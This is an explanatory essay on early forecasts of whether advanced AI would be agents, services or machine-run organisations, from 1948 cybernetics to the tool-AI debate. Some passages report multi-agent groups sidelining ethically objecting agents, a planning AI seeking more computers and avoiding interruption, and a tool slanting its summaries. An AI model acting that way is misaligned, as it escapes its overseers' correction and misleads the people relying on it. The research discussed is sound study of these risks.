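# Agents or automated organisations: early forecasts of the form advanced AI would take

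## The question and the terms it needs

Forecasters have disagreed for decades about the form advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would take. Many expected agents, systems that receive a task much as an employee does, work out the steps and carry them out. Others expected institutions, meaning companies, laboratories and offices in which machines do most of the work, perhaps without any single machine that resembles a worker. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, described the AI of the future as an "automated organization" in an interview with Andersen (2023) for *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*. Cotton-Barratt, in *Looking back from 2041*, imagined companies that automate one task after another until hardly any human managers remain. Still others expected services, bounded functions that people call on as needed.

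This disagreement is separate from the better-known one about dates. Two forecasters can agree that machines will handle most insurance claims by 2035 and still expect very different kinds of system to do the work.

### What the words mean

"Agent" is the most ambiguous term here. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, list seven definitions from computer science. The oldest, from a 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it, which includes a thermostat. Some recent ones require planning, or action towards a goal over an extended period that nobody specified in advance. Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the word assume everyone else shares their definition. The narrow sense is the useful one for forecasts about the form of AI. In this sense, an agent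 is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. A unitary agent combines its goals, knowledge and planning in one system, as a person does.

Tool AI answers or recommends and leaves the action to a person. For example, the insurer Allianz's Insurance Copilot flags things a claims handler might miss, but the handler checks the information and makes the final decision. An AI service is a bounded function, such as translation or design, that AI supplies on request. A system can be both, since the first term concerns who acts and the second concerns where the job ends. A system that pays small claims automatically is not tool AI, because it takes the action itself, but it is still a service because its job ends when the claim closes.

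A workflow is a sequence of steps that people or software fix in advance, some of which call an AI model. According to *Building effective agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, code written beforehand decides which step comes next in a workflow, whereas the model decides in an agent. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks where predictability matters, and agents for problems where nobody can predict how many steps will be needed. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

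Agents and automated organisations both depend on scaffolding, the software that connects models to tools, memory and one another. A language model alone turns text into more text. Without scaffolding, it cannot open a policy file or retrieve details of yesterday's phone call. The same model can therefore be tool AI in one product and an agent in another, depending on its scaffolding.

Several agents that divide work and exchange results form a multi-agent system. An automated organisation is a company or other institution in which AI does most of the work, including management. An insurer whose machines settle every claim does not qualify if human managers still run the business. Philosophers call a group a group agent when it is useful to treat it as a single agent with its own goals, as people commonly treat a company. Researchers measure how large a job an AI can take on by its time horizon,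 which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. An AI with a two-hour horizon at 50% finishes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours.

### One claims department, automated three ways

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes an insurance claim from a homeowner in Adelaide whose food, worth 250 Australian dollars, spoiled after a storm cut the power for 20 hours. There are at least three ways an insurer could automate the department that receives this claim.

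An insurer could use a general agent as a claims handler. The agent reads the claim, looks up the policy, searches for a record of the storm and, if the photograph of the fridge is too dark, asks the customer for another. After each step, it looks at the result and chooses the next step. The same agent could then handle a claim for a burst pipe without being rebuilt.

The insurer could instead build a fixed workflow with short model calls. Software extracts the text from the customer's documents, a model checks the date and the policy number, a rule compares the amount with the limit, and the payment goes out. If a check is uncertain, the claim goes into a person's queue. A different kind of claim, such as one for a burst pipe, needs a new workflow.

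Or the whole insurer could consist of AI agents, including the managers. Some would handle claims, others would audit them, and others would decide how many handlers to run, how much to spend on fraud checks and whether to keep selling food cover in Adelaide.

| | General agent as claims handler | Fixed workflow | Insurer staffed and managed by AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goals | A human manager, who instructs the agent | The people who designed the process | AI managers, within limits that owners and the law impose |
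| Who plans | The agent, claim by claim | The designers, once, in advance | Planning agents, for single claims and for the business |
| Who remembers | The agent, through notes and records that its scaffolding keeps | The claims database; each model call starts afresh | Shared files, queues and messages; no one agent need hold the whole |
| Who answers for errors | The insurer, through the manager who supervises the agent | The insurer, through whoever approved the process or decided the doubtful case | The company on paper; which person stands behind it is unclear |

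Actual insurers mix these designs. Besides its Copilot, Allianz runs something very like the fixed workflow for pet insurance in Germany, where 49.7% of claims in 2025 went through fully automatically, according to Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. For spoiled food claims in Australia, it runs Project Nemo, which passes each claim through seven AI agents: a planner, a security monitor, and specialists in coverage, weather, fraud, payout and audit. They finish in under five minutes, and a person then makes the payment decision. Allianz calls all seven of them agents, but each makes one narrow check, and in the published account they follow a settled routine. By the definitions above, Nemo therefore looks closer to a workflow than to seven hired handlers.

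### Where the forecasts part

An organisation can consist of agents, so the two terms can describe the same system at different scales. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI Organizations" for any set of language-model agents that take different roles, communicate and work towards a common goal. Its examples are multi-agent systems, with 3 to 16 agents in the consulting version, and are far from being companies. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that agents which individually fall short of general intelligence could form group agents, as people do in corporations, and that general intelligence might first appear in the group. Conversely, a manager who hands a claim to "the agent" may be dealing with a system that splits the job among a dozen helpers and returns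 one answer.

Forecasts of agents and forecasts of automated companies differ in the unit that developers build, the order of events, and who or what has control. The different nouns alone do not make the forecasts contradictory.

The unit is whatever a developer sells and a buyer installs, which might be a general worker, a single function or a whole department. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the most capable model costs too much for most tasks, so buyers will pick cheaper specialists over a general worker and the effort will go into coordinating them. But a buyer can install a general agent without redesigning the department around it. Researchers still disagree about this. *Position* (2026) argues for systems of agents over scaling up one large model, but concedes that most research centres on single models and that no one has yet proved systems of agents are better overall.

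The order of development matters because different routes can lead to the same AI-run company. If capable general agents come first, an insurer can copy its best AI claims handler a thousand times, put some of the copies in charge of the others, and quickly become an AI-run company. If automated workflows come first, the claims department changes piece by piece around whatever machines do reliably, and a general AI claims handler may never appear. Since the finished company would not reveal which forecast was right, the evidence has to come from the years before it.

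Control means the power to change the goal, overrule a decision or stop the work. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy, the capacity to act without outside direction, as a matter of degree and as separate from generality, the range of things a system can do. A very capable system may therefore have much less autonomy than a simple one. Autonomy can also vary within one company. Allianz's chief transformation officer for services says of Nemo that payout decisions "are never automated", yet nearly half of the company's German pet insurance claims need no human decision. Neither kind of claim is hard, so the difference comes from a choice about where to involve a person.

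### Why the form matters

If advanced AI takes the form of single agents, testing the agent covers much of the safety problem. But an organisation of agents may behave badly even when every member behaves well. Shen and colleagues tested this on 12 tasks, including writing proposals for consulting clients and software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. They gave each task to a single agent and to a group of agents, all built on Claude Opus 4.1. On average, the groups met the business goals better but followed the model's published rules of conduct less closely. Human raters, who did not know which proposals came from groups, scored the ethics of the consulting proposals on a scale from 0 to 1, giving single agents an average of 0.72 and groups 0.38.

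Two patterns in the transcripts may explain the gap. A managing agent split the job into pieces, and a constraint that nobody wrote into a piece was lost. When some agents raised ethical objections, the others stopped emailing them. The same could happen in a claims department if an agent told only to hold down payouts never learned that the customer was elderly and had no heating. The gap depends on the model and the task, though, so the result is more a warning than a general rule. With the newer Opus 4.5, the gap nearly closed in the consulting and sepsis tasks but stayed as wide as before in a third setting, a news recommender. The GPT models mostly did not show it. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that audit and review can make a group of AI agents more dependable than any of its members, just as human institutions do not assume that their members are reliable.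 On either view, the structure of the organisation needs testing as well as the models in it. Tomašev and colleagues compare the task to governing a system rather than instilling values in one mind.

Form also determines what the law can hold responsible. An AI agent has no legal standing, so when a hired agent wrongly refuses a claim, the customer sues the insurer. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the law of agency already has principles for scope of authority, loyalty and delegation to subagents that could help in such cases. A company is a legal person whoever or whatever runs it, so a customer can easily sue an AI-run insurer too. Holding that insurer to account is hard, however, because fines and prison terms work on directors who fear them. Oxford Law Blogs (2021) raises the question of who should be liable when AI controls a corporation in place of a human board. Oxford Law Blogs'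 *Artificial Persons in the AI Age* (2024) raises the further question of whether the modern corporation is an autonomous system even with people in it. If it is, handing control to AI changes less than it appears to. Tracing an error to its source also becomes hard when dozens of agents contributed to it, which Tomašev and colleagues call the "problem of many hands". Regulators in the United States have started with the company. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Claims Lose the Paper Chase as AI Gets to Work*, state authorities are piloting a tool in 12 states to assess how insurers use AI in claims, underwriting and fraud detection.

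The form AI takes also affects which jobs are at risk. A general agent threatens posts whose full range of duties it can cover. A workflow takes over tasks, starting with frequent and simple ones, and leaves people with the difficult cases. An AI-run company threatens managers as well as claims handlers. The claims trade in late 2026 offers mixed evidence. Davis (2026) reports in *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions* that these leaders want AI to take over tasks but leave decisions alone. Meanwhile, a vendor, CLARA Analytics, is selling what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex injury claims, which the workflow pattern would leave to people. Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026) covered that launch in the same month that the journal reported the insurer State Farm would add 3,000 claims jobs the next year.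 The launch and the hiring plan do not settle which posts will go first, but they show why an insurer's staff would want to know which form AI will take.

### How to score a forecast

Statements about the future differ in how much their authors staked on them, and a fair score has to respect that.

A dated prediction names an event and a time. Andersen reported that in 2023 the median guess on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was that artificial general intelligence would arrive around 2026. Three and a half years earlier, it had been around 2050. People can check such a forecast when the date comes, provided that someone wrote down beforehand what would count as the event. Even then, a median is hard to prove wrong, because it leaves half the probability for later dates. When a forecaster gives a probability, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between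 the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, and lower is better. It takes many scores to judge how good a forecaster is.

Events can confirm an undated expectation, such as Sutskever's, but the passing of any particular day cannot refute it. A fair test is whether the things people build have moved towards the expected form, and whether a rival form arrived first. It is legitimate to conclude that such an expectation has not been met yet without concluding that it was wrong.

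Scenarios need the most care because they often contain dates. Cotton-Barratt puts the first companies without human workers in 2032 but states that the story is "not a prediction", so readers should not judge him right or wrong by what happens that year. They can still test the mechanism he describes, for instance by checking whether firms reshape their work around whatever automates well. If firms do, the scenario becomes more plausible, but it still doesn't count as a correct prediction.

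Some rules apply to all three kinds. Words should keep the meaning they had for the forecaster, because the definition can decide the result. By the 1995 textbook definition, every forecast of agents came true long ago, while by a strict enough one none ever will. Demonstration, sale and ordinary use are different stages of arrival, so a demonstration does not fulfil a forecast of ordinary use. The unit, the order of events and the place of control should be marked separately, since a forecaster can easily get one right and another wrong. Forecasts of institutions also need a sign of arrival agreed in advance, because otherwise supporters can announce success whenever they like and critics can keep denying it. Tomašev and colleagues concede that general intelligence spread across many agents may have no clear moment of arrival, and they propose watching for networks that routinely solve,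 across many fields, problems that no single member could solve alone.

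## Machine-run organisations foretold before language models, 1948 to 2016

The idea that machines might run an institution is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence", which dates from 1955. The first people to write about it imagined machines running governments, factories and companies rather than anything like a mechanical employee. Most of them also explained why they expected this, so readers can check their reasoning as well as their predictions.

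### A machine to govern

On 28 December 1948 the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* published an article by Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar and logician, about a machine that could govern. Dubarle was reviewing *Cybernetics*, in which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. Triclot (2010) points out in *La machine à gouverner* that the book was only two months old and that hardly any machine yet deserved to be called a computer.

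Dubarle began with devices that already existed or seemed feasible. Anti-aircraft batteries had predictors that estimated where a pilot under fire would probably fly next. A machine might soon handle every operation of a postal cheque centre, and later those of a bank. Another might beat the average chess player. All of them gathered data, worked on a set problem and either gave the answer or acted on it. Dubarle then imagined a machine that took in figures on production and markets, allowed for the average psychology of the population, and predicted what would probably happen. It might even cover a state's whole system of political decisions. The full text is in Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021), a pamphlet by a French group hostile to such technology.

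He argued that this was possible in principle. Human affairs can be predicted only as probabilities, but so can the course of an aircraft, and the predictor worked despite that. A game player chooses the best move among probable outcomes, and he took the chess machine as proof that a machine could do the same. Government would then be a game in the mathematician John von Neumann's sense, with the state as the best-informed player and the only one coordinating all the others' decisions. Without violence, it could leave everyone else to choose between ruin and cooperation with the plan.

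Dubarle did not expect the machine soon, because the rules of human affairs, unlike those of chess, change as people react to each result, sometimes very quickly. His example was the Gallup poll, which had just failed to predict Harry Truman's victory in the American presidential election. He thought prediction could become stable only if most people failed to understand what was happening to them or willingly left their decisions to a privileged few. He warned of the machine as a possibility and set no date for it.

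Wiener, in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, quoted Dubarle at length but disagreed about where the danger was. He thought the machine was far too crude to take control by itself, because it could not account for the vast range of things that people might do. But a ruler or a faction could use it to increase their control over everyone else, and politicians could also govern by techniques as narrow as if a machine had devised them. He thought a governing machine of a sort was already operating on both sides of the Cold War, in the form of a mechanical way of making policy that a machine-like group of men followed. He called offices, laboratories, armies and corporations "machines of flesh and blood". On this view, the most important question about automating an institution is who chooses its purposes.

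No government built the machine. Triclot argues that a milder version of the idea survived in France, where the computer became above all an instrument for managing organisations. Louis Couffignal, who designed early French calculating machines, modelled their layout on an office of human calculators. Triclot also notes that Dubarle missed the idea of a universal machine, one device that can run any program. Dubarle listed separate devices with separate functions, so by later standards his forecast was closer to AI services than to a general agent.

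### What computers would do to middle managers

Automation was easier to foresee in companies than in states. In 1955 the American journal *Management Science* published "Automatic Management", which forecast that scientific research would make management increasingly automatic. The forecast people remember is "Management in the 1980's", which two American professors, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, published in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958. It brought the term "information technology" into use. They used the term to mean fast data processing, mathematical methods for making decisions and, in future, programs that would simulate higher thinking.

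Leavitt and Whisler reasoned by analogy with the factory. Earlier in the century, engineers had taken planning away from shop-floor workers, leaving them to carry out other people's plans. Leavitt and Whisler expected information technology to do the same to many middle managers. Large companies had delegated decisions partly because nobody at the top could follow everything below. With computers, top managers could follow it, and would take decisions back. Technology Decisions' *Management in the 2040s* explains that middle management would then split. Some classes of job would lose status while others moved up into the top group, and the line between top and middle would become harder to cross.

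Later readers simplified the forecast and made it more dramatic. *Information Technology and Work Organization* (Crowston and Malone, 1987) describes it as a prediction of the demise of middle management. But much of the original forecast could come true in a company with as many middle managers as before, if their work had become more routine.

Two assessments of Leavitt and Whisler's article differ, and neither is based on measurements of companies. *Technology Decisions* finds the article's picture close to the business world that eventually emerged, though it notes that the article offered no empirical evidence. A chapter in Myers's *The Impact of Computers on Management* is less favourable, treating the article as an example of extrapolating the rapid progress of the 1950s into the 1980s.

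### Measured against company hierarchies

*The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003) used confidential pay data that the consulting firm Hewitt Associates collected on about 300 large American companies between 1986 and 1999, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Flattening Corporation*. The records included job descriptions and reporting lines. Because the data followed companies over several years, the two economists could see whether a given hierarchy changed, instead of comparing one set of firms with another.

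At the companies studied, the number of positions reporting directly to the chief executive rose from about four in 1986 to about seven in 1998. The number of levels between the chief executive and the division heads, the lowest managers responsible for a profit, fell by roughly a quarter. Division heads who moved closer to the top also received higher pay and larger long-term incentives, which suggests that the companies had changed more than their organisation charts.

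Hierarchies did get thinner at roughly the time Leavitt and Whisler had predicted, but it is less clear whether power was recentralised, as they expected. Rajan and Wulf read the change as the opposite, a delegation of authority. Wulf later came closer to the 1958 view, arguing in "The Flattened Firm: Not as Advertised" (2012) that firms with fewer layers can have more control and decision-making at the top.

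The data cannot show what happened to middle managers as a whole, because they stop at the division heads and most middle managers work below that level. *The Flattening of Corporate Management*, a summary from NBER, the American research body that issued the paper, reports a fall in the number of middle managers. That is fair only for the upper layers.

The cause of the flattening is also in doubt. Guadalupe and Wulf (2010), in *The Flattening Firm and Product Market Competition*, used freer trade as a natural experiment because it exposed some companies to much more foreign competition than others. Competition led companies to remove positions between the chief executive and the division managers and to have more managers report directly to the chief executive. Computers may have made this easier, but competition, which Leavitt and Whisler did not mention, caused part of the flattening.

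*Middle Management Downsizing* (1997) examined computers directly, after three decades in which some studies had linked them to fewer middle managers and others to more. It compared 155 American city governments, taking into account who made the decisions. Greater use of computers went with fewer middle managers where leaders made both general and computing decisions centrally, and with more where people lower down made both. This pattern fits Wiener's view better than Leavitt and Whisler's, because the effect of computers depended on who controlled them. The evidence suggests that the 1958 forecast was right that upper hierarchies would change shape, but that its explanation was much weaker.

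### Simon and the jobs that would last

Herbert Simon, the American economist and pioneer of AI, went further in his 1960 essay "The Corporation: Will It Be Managed by Machines?". He and his colleague Allen Newell had already announced, in a passage that Myers's volume quotes, that computers were about to reach judgement and intuition, the core of managerial work. Looking ahead to 1985 in the essay, Simon predicted that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to perform "any and all human functions in organizations". Langlois (2002) revisits the essay in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* and quotes it at length.

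Simon expected companies to keep employing people. He distinguished what machines could do from how companies would use them, which he thought economics would decide. He argued from comparative advantage, the principle that each job should go to whoever is relatively better at it, even if someone else is better at everything. If computers did arithmetic a thousand times faster than bookkeepers but took dictation only a hundred times faster than stenographers, companies would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. Similarly, if computers were a hundred times faster than executives at investment decisions but only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, computers would make the investment decisions and executives would handle the grievances.

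This works as long as machine time is scarce. Suppose an hour of it costs as much as fifty hours of human work. A company saves money by automating bookkeeping, dictation and investment, but loses money if it automates the handling of grievances. Once the price drops below ten hours of human work, the machine is cheaper for grievances too, and people keep that job only by accepting lower pay. Comparative advantage explains which work people would do, but does not guarantee how much they would earn from it.

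To predict which jobs would last, Simon also considered how systems cope with an unpredictable world. Designers can make a system adaptable, or they can simplify its surroundings. Langlois illustrates the choice with travel across the American continent. Explorers on foot could adapt to rough ground, whereas a locomotive needed someone to level the ground and lay track. Businesses generally find it cheaper to simplify the surroundings and have people deal with whatever does not fit.

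Simon expected several groups of workers to remain. Some would do small jobs of hand and eye that were not worth automating, and others would maintain the machines. Managers would remain too, but would spend less time supervising and more dealing with unusual problems. Designers would plan products, processes and, at the highest level, organisations. Personal services would last because other people are the least predictable environment to work in. "Perhaps more of us will be salesmen", he wrote.

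Langlois thinks these predictions about work held up remarkably well, and the growth of services supports him. Simon's prediction about machines failed, however. He expected computers to match the brain's problem-solving within about ten years, and human eyes, hands and legs later, but in 1985 they matched none of these. The success on jobs is therefore less impressive than it looks. Simon argued that people would keep the flexible work even though machines could do it, because machines had better uses. People actually kept it because no machine could do it, so the outcome in 1985 didn't test his argument.

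### A factory with a brain, and a country with a control room

In 1960 Stafford Beer, a British management theorist who worked for the steelmaker United Steel, described a cybernetic factory. One part would sense the state of orders, supplies and production, and another would turn decisions into instructions. An adaptive brain between them was meant to keep the plant stable through disturbances nobody had foreseen.

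Beer doubted that a digital computer could be that brain, and he looked for a living one. In one experiment he got water fleas to swallow iron filings so that magnets could influence them. None of his organisms controlled a factory. At one of United Steel's rolling mills he developed the flow of statistics that such a brain would need, but human managers had to do its job.

Beer got his largest chance in Chile. In 1971 Salvador Allende's socialist government was taking over companies faster than it could find people to run them, and Fernando Flores, an official at the state development corporation, asked Beer for help. The resulting project, Cybersyn, had a telex network to connect factories with the capital, software to analyse their figures, a simulator of the economy, and an operations room with seven chairs and wall displays.

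Cybersyn's software would compare a few daily indicators from each factory with their expected range. If one looked abnormal, the software would alert the factory's managers first, and the next level up only if they had not fixed the problem within an agreed time. People would still have to work out what was wrong and what to do, so Cybersyn would have automated only the detection and routing of problems. A British newspaper nevertheless announced in January 1973 that a computer was running Chile.

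Cybersyn's telex network worked best. When truck owners went on strike in October 1972, the government used it to locate vehicles and goods and direct supplies around the blockages. The software processed data from some factories, often too late to be of much use, and the simulator stayed experimental. Beer's team built a prototype of the operations room, but the government never ran the economy from it. Eden Medina tells the project's history in *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (2011). The military coup of 11 September 1973 ended the work early, so Cybersyn is poor evidence about whether the complete design could have succeeded. The strike does show that a fast network among human decision-makers was useful without the rest of the system.

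### Companies made of code

In the 2010s some programmers wanted to remove managers entirely. Haldar, in *The Automatic Corporation*, an undated essay written after the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, describes a company as a feedback loop that offers products, observes sales and adjusts. He suggests that management costs grow with size because people at the top lack detail and people at the bottom lack the overall picture, whereas software could use both. The chief executive would become an engineer who fixes bugs, watches dashboards and gets a call if something goes badly wrong. Haldar predicts a few small automatic corporations "by the end of the decade", but nobody can fairly score this prediction without knowing when he wrote the essay.

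Some programmers saw Bitcoin as a possible model for a machine-run organisation. Bitcoin runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that many computers keep in agreement without a central owner. In September 2013 the programmer Daniel Larimer proposed thinking of such a system as a decentralised autonomous corporation. Its coins resemble shares, its software serves as its bylaws, and it pays the people whose computers maintain the ledger. Vitalik Buterin, who later co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, developed the idea the same month in *Bitcoin Magazine*. He asked whether software could replace a company's managers, instead of starting with its workers as automation usually does, and hire people for whatever it could not do itself.

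In this design, code holds the company's money and pays it out when certain conditions are met. Token holders can vote on spending or rule changes. People still write software, deliver goods or deal with customers, and the code pays them. In 2014 Buterin described this as automation at the centre and humans at the edges, the reverse of a factory in which human managers direct robots. He used the broader term "decentralised autonomous organisation", or DAO, for bodies that need not pay dividends.

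Code on a blockchain can check some conditions for payment, such as whether money arrived or a vote reached a majority, but not whether a contractor's website is any good. Somebody has to judge that, by voting or by reporting to the code. The design therefore automates enforcing decisions much more than making them.

The best-known attempt was The DAO, an investment fund on Ethereum that took its name from the general term "DAO". Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote the code and opened the fund to the public on 30 April 2016. In four weeks more than 11,000 people put in about 150 million dollars' worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Anyone could propose a project, token holders would vote, and the code would release the money. Human "curators" checked the addresses that could receive it.

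The DAO also let investors leave by moving their share into a separate fund. The code sent the ether first and reduced the investor's balance afterwards. On Ethereum the recipient can be a program, which runs when the ether arrives. On 17 June an attacker used such a program to withdraw the same share repeatedly before the balance was reduced. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether, close to a third of the fund and worth around 50 million dollars at the time.

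Nothing in the code distinguished this from a legitimate withdrawal, and the fund's terms gave the code priority over any description of it. The attacker could not spend the ether for several weeks because new funds had a waiting period. Meanwhile, Ethereum's developers and users argued about what to do. On 20 July most of them adopted a change to the blockchain that moved the ether to where investors could reclaim it. Those who objected kept the old blockchain running as Ethereum Classic.

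So people outside the organisation made the most important decision of its short life, using a process its rules did not provide for. Humans had also managed it more than the idea suggested. The US Securities and Exchange Commission concluded in 2017 that The DAO's tokens were securities, partly because investors had relied on the managerial efforts of Slock.it's founders and the curators.

### The unforeseen case

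Langlois's distinction between parametric and structural variation helps to explain why these schemes stopped where they did. Parametric variation is variety within a known set of possibilities, such as the processors and drives on a computer maker's order form, and structural variation is anything outside that set. By 2002 computers had made parametric variation easy to handle but had done little for structural variation. An insurer can list the dates, amounts and causes that a claim for spoiled food may contain, and software can process every combination, but the insurer cannot list every unusual claim it will receive.

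The older forecasts were strongest on rules and the flow of information, where a designer can list the possibilities. Elsewhere, they left the problem unsolved or gave it to a person. Dubarle had no answer to a population that changes its behaviour once it sees the prediction. Beer knew exactly what he was missing but could not build it. *Will Management Be Automated By 1975*, a 1968 comment in *Management Science*, accepted that management could be called automated if that meant using systems planning, modern machines and mathematical techniques, but distinguished this from the idea that "all decisions can be made in advance".

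To fill this gap, a company needed a machine that could interpret a situation its designers had not described and choose a sensible next step. The machine did not have to resemble a person. Wiener had already considered the consequences of building one. He wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn is completely literal-minded, so people should examine its rules before they let it decide anything for them. A machine that can learn escapes that limit, but it will not necessarily decide as they would have done, or in a way they would accept.

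## The case for agents assigned to tasks

Some early writers on AI assumed that someone would build the machine Beer had lacked, one that could cope with situations nobody had described to it, and asked what people would do with it. The usual answer eventually became that people would give it a goal and leave the rest to it, as they would with a capable assistant. That forecast combines the idea of a machine with general intelligence and the idea of software that does errands, which have separate histories.

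### Good's machine and Maes's assistants

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician Irving John Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought someone would probably build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

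Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but a machine that could only design better machines would start the same intelligence explosion. His argument therefore doesn't show that the machine must be good at everything.

*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) described machines that would tackle the hardest problems in science and make political and economic suggestions. Good called these machines oracles and did not picture them as workers. Simple robots would take orders from people, though their "brains" would sit in the main machines. He expected the machines to communicate much faster than a human committee can, probably in a hierarchy. If they were linked tightly enough, he remarked, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. He guessed that all this would happen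 in 1978.

The idea of delegating errands to software arose because most programs of the early 1990s required users to start every task and monitor every event themselves. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought untrained users would never cope with large networks this way. Lecture notes from Brandeis University quote her 1994 proposal for "indirect management", in which a program works beside the user like a personal assistant and can start tasks itself. MIT News' *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, published in 1995, describes several such programs that her group had built. One learned to sort e-mail from what its user did with earlier messages, and another found times for meetings.

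By 1997 the group had agents that could trade in an online marketplace called Kasbah. Someone selling a U2 album could tell an agent to ask for 12 dollars, accept no less than 9, take up to two months and keep the price high until near the end. The agent then negotiated with buyers. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from public debates in which Maes described Kasbah to Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland. She argued that overloaded people have no choice but to delegate, however good their controls are, just as she would still take her car to a mechanic if it had a perfect interface for repairing the engine.

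Shneiderman wanted software to show people more and leave the decisions to them. He displayed a chart of 4,700 young offenders with odd lines running across it. The lines turned out to be groups of people the police had brought in on the same day for drug possession, and he doubted that anyone could have programmed an agent to look for that pattern. He also worried about responsibility. A colleague photographed one debate with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, which focused on the poster behind the speakers and spoiled almost all the pictures. Shneiderman thought that he, his colleague and the manufacturer might each bear part of the blame.

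The agents of the 1990s mostly disappointed their supporters. Nwana and Ndumu (1999) reported in *A Perspective on Software Agents Research* that the field had quietly dropped the idea of an assistant that watches a user work and learns to help with any task. Such an assistant would need to know the software thoroughly, keep a model of the user and work out what the user was trying to do. Building all this was hardly worth the trouble for simple tasks, and the assistant could not help with hard ones without a deep understanding that nobody knew how to give it. Narrower programs survived, such as recommenders for films and music.

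Maes never promised general intelligence, and in remarks collected by Elon University she doubted that anyone would ever build very intelligent agents with common sense. Her forecast was about how people would relate to software and did not depend on Good's ultraintelligent machine, though later writers combined the two ideas.

### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted the possible forms of a superhuman AI into four types in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-term objectives. A tool is software not designed to pursue goals.

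Oracles and tools both count as tool AI in the sense used here, but an oracle may have a goal, such as giving correct answers, and might do unwelcome things to achieve it, whereas a tool only runs its calculation. The employee-like agent of most forecasts is a genie, while a sovereign would be closer to a chief executive whom no board can dismiss.

Bostrom did not think tools would be enough. He argued that a modern economy contains too many kinds of task for anyone to write special-purpose software for them all, and that some of the tasks would change before the work was finished. Software that could find tasks that needed doing and learn to do them by itself would have a great advantage. But it would have to learn, reason and plan across many fields, so it would have general intelligence. The pseudonymous American writer Gwern quotes the relevant passages in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent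 AIs*, an essay first published in 2016 and later expanded.

This is an argument for generality, and it was a good one against the software of 2014, which programmers mostly built one function at a time. It is less clearly an argument for agents, because a general system could learn any task on request and still only give advice.

### The proposal to keep AI as a tool

Two years before Bostrom's book, Holden Karnofsky argued that the natural form for advanced AI was a system that gives advice. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and people kept asking him to assess the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of superhuman AI. Karnofsky (2012) objected in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that the institute assumed such an AI would be an agent.

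Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores many routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take it, change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described such a program as having two steps. It calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given the data, and then summarises the result for a person. An agent takes the same first step but then carries out the action. If programmers can separate the steps, they can always make the second one a display instead. Almost all existing software allowed this separation, so he thought a tool should be the "default picture" of how general AI would work. He also thought a tool would be much safer, because deception would serve no purpose in a program that only displays its results.

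Karnofsky answered several objections in advance. One was that an AI would have to rewrite its own code to become very intelligent, and would become an agent in the process. He replied that the rewriting could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a new tool. Another was that gathering data is itself a kind of action. He replied that a tool could work from a fixed set of data and recommend what else to collect, and that people could stop reviewing particular kinds of request once these had proved reliable. A third was that developers racing for power would choose agents. He granted that they might, but thought that people so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories.

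The answer about data describes how a tool becomes an agent. Each time people drop a review that has never found a problem, the program does a little more by itself. Karnofsky saw this as careful testing, and it may well be, but by the end the program acts without anyone checking it.

The institute's director, Luke Muehlhauser, read a draft and admitted that his organisation had not addressed the tool idea clearly in writing. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky then addressed it in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He classed the proposal as a planning oracle that does not modify itself, and so as one more design that somebody would have to show was safe. Judging a route takes only a map and a measure of distance, but a plan to cure a disease could have too many consequences for any reviewer to follow, and the program would need a good idea of what people care about to choose which ones to display.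 Gwern reports a similar point from Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who worked with Bostrom, that a summary might leave out the most important drawback or put the plan in its most attractive light.

Bostrom's own worry was about the first step, in which a program has to search for a very good plan. A sophisticated program may plan how to search, and it might find that the search would go better with more computers, or with nobody able to interrupt it. On this view, calculating can't be kept separate from acting, because a powerful calculation already contains actions. *Tools want to become agents* adds a simpler possibility, which it calls a somewhat weaker argument. If someone asks a tool for the best plan, and the tool is the most capable resource that person has, the best plan may be one that the tool carries out.

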